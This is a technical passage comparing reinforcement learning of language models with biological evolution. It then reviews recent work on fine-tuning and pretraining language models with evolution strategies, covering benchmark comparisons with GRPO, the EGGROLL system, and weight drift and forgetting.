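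RL uses feedback differently from evolution, even where the feedback looks similar. Backpropagation computes which way to move every weight at once. A mutation is random, and its effect is tested only by how well its carriers survive and reproduce. The gradient contains no more information about the task than the reward does, but it greatly reduces the amount of trial and error needed.

Language models also learn in the opposite order from animals. An animal inherits a genome shaped by survival, which is a sparse signal, and then learns from dense signals. By the time a language model gets sparse feedback, it has already learned from dense signals, and some of its attempts can succeed.

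Evolution had no such preparation, but it also never needed a first success in the same sense, because selection can act whenever some organisms leave more offspring than others. Under pass/fail grading, GRPO gets no signal from a group of rollouts that all fail, because their scores are identical. Selection is therefore closer to a partial score, such as the share of tests a program passes, than to a pass/fail verdict.

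RL and natural selection both test many candidates in parallel. The rollouts in an RL batch come from the same model, or nearly the same one, and differ mainly because of random sampling. In a species, almost every individual has a different genome, and the population stays varied after selection. A rare variant can survive for generations until conditions favour it. In a language model, alternatives exist only as probabilities produced by a single set of weights, and RL can make them very unlikely as it reinforces other outputs.

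Sexual recombination can combine useful variants that arose in different families. Adding up gradients from different rollouts has a similar effect, but it doesn't require two carriers to meet.

### Evolution strategies for language models

Some researchers have trained language models by a method that borrows directly from evolution. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned every weight of models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. For each update, they made 30 versions of the model by adding small random changes to all its weights. Each version answered the training questions, always choosing its most probable next token, and received one overall score. The training program rescaled the 30 scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then updated the original weights θ:

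θ ← θ + α × (1/30) × Σ Z_i ε_i.

Here ε_i is the random change in version i, Z_i is its rescaled score and α is the learning rate. The update moves the model towards changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

The method is less like biological evolution than its name suggests. The program discards every version of the model after using its score, so none survives to have offspring. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, derive the update from the same formula as the policy gradient, with a random set of weights in place of a random output. They also prove that, for a broad class of tasks, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient if the random changes are small enough.

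Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies beat GRPO on all seven models, usually by a wide margin. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reran two of the comparisons with the same evolution code but a different version of GRPO, and evolution strategies no longer came out ahead. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the two methods performed roughly equally on a newer model.

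| Model | Experiment | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | Hoy and colleagues | 75.1% to 78.6% | 74.5% |

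With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, GRPO scored almost four times as high in the second experiment as in the first. Much of evolution strategies' original lead was therefore probably due to a weak GRPO baseline, although Qiu and colleagues had searched for good settings for each model. Abdi and colleagues describe evolution strategies as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, but with Llama, evolution strategies trailed by 22 points on Countdown.

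The method also discards information that RL uses. Suppose each of the 30 versions answers 200 questions, and each answer passes or fails. RL could use up to 6,000 bits, one per verdict. Evolution strategies keep only the number of passes for each version, which has 201 possible values and so provides at most 7.7 bits, or about 230 bits for all 30 versions. They can still match GRPO, which suggests that the number of bits in the verdicts did not limit either method on these tasks.

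EGGROLL, a system by Sarkar and colleagues, makes this compactness practical. Each computer generates its random changes from a known seed, tests them and sends the others only a score. Every computer can then recreate all the changes and calculate the same update, without exchanging gradients for billions of weights. EGGROLL also uses low-rank changes, like those in a LoRA adapter, and this made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models with large populations.

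Sarkar and colleagues used this system to pretrain a small language model from scratch without gradients, with populations of up to 1,048,576. Its loss on new text reached 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a different type of model trained by plain gradient descent. Neither model was good, since a loss of 3 bits per token is less than 1 bit per byte at a typical four bytes per token. But the experiment shows that one score per version can support pretraining if the population is large enough. They found that very small populations could not support it.

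Most of what the method does to the weights is noise. Hoy and colleagues show that in directions that don't affect the score, the weights follow a random walk, whose length after T updates is

α × √(dT/N),

where d is the number of weights and N the number of versions. For their Qwen3 model, with 4 billion weights, 30 versions, 100 updates and α = 0.00075, this gives 86.6. The measured change was 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. Because the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the part of each update that consistently follows the score can have a length of at most about α, so 100 updates could add no more than 0.075. Nearly all the movement was random.

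The model could tolerate this because most directions had little effect on the task, though they sometimes harmed performance on other tasks. After training on four tasks in turn, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, the test of following instructions, the score rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found a clearer decline on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With evolution strategies, accuracy fell by about 10% from its peak as training continued, even after the model had stopped improving at Countdown, while with GRPO it stayed stable.
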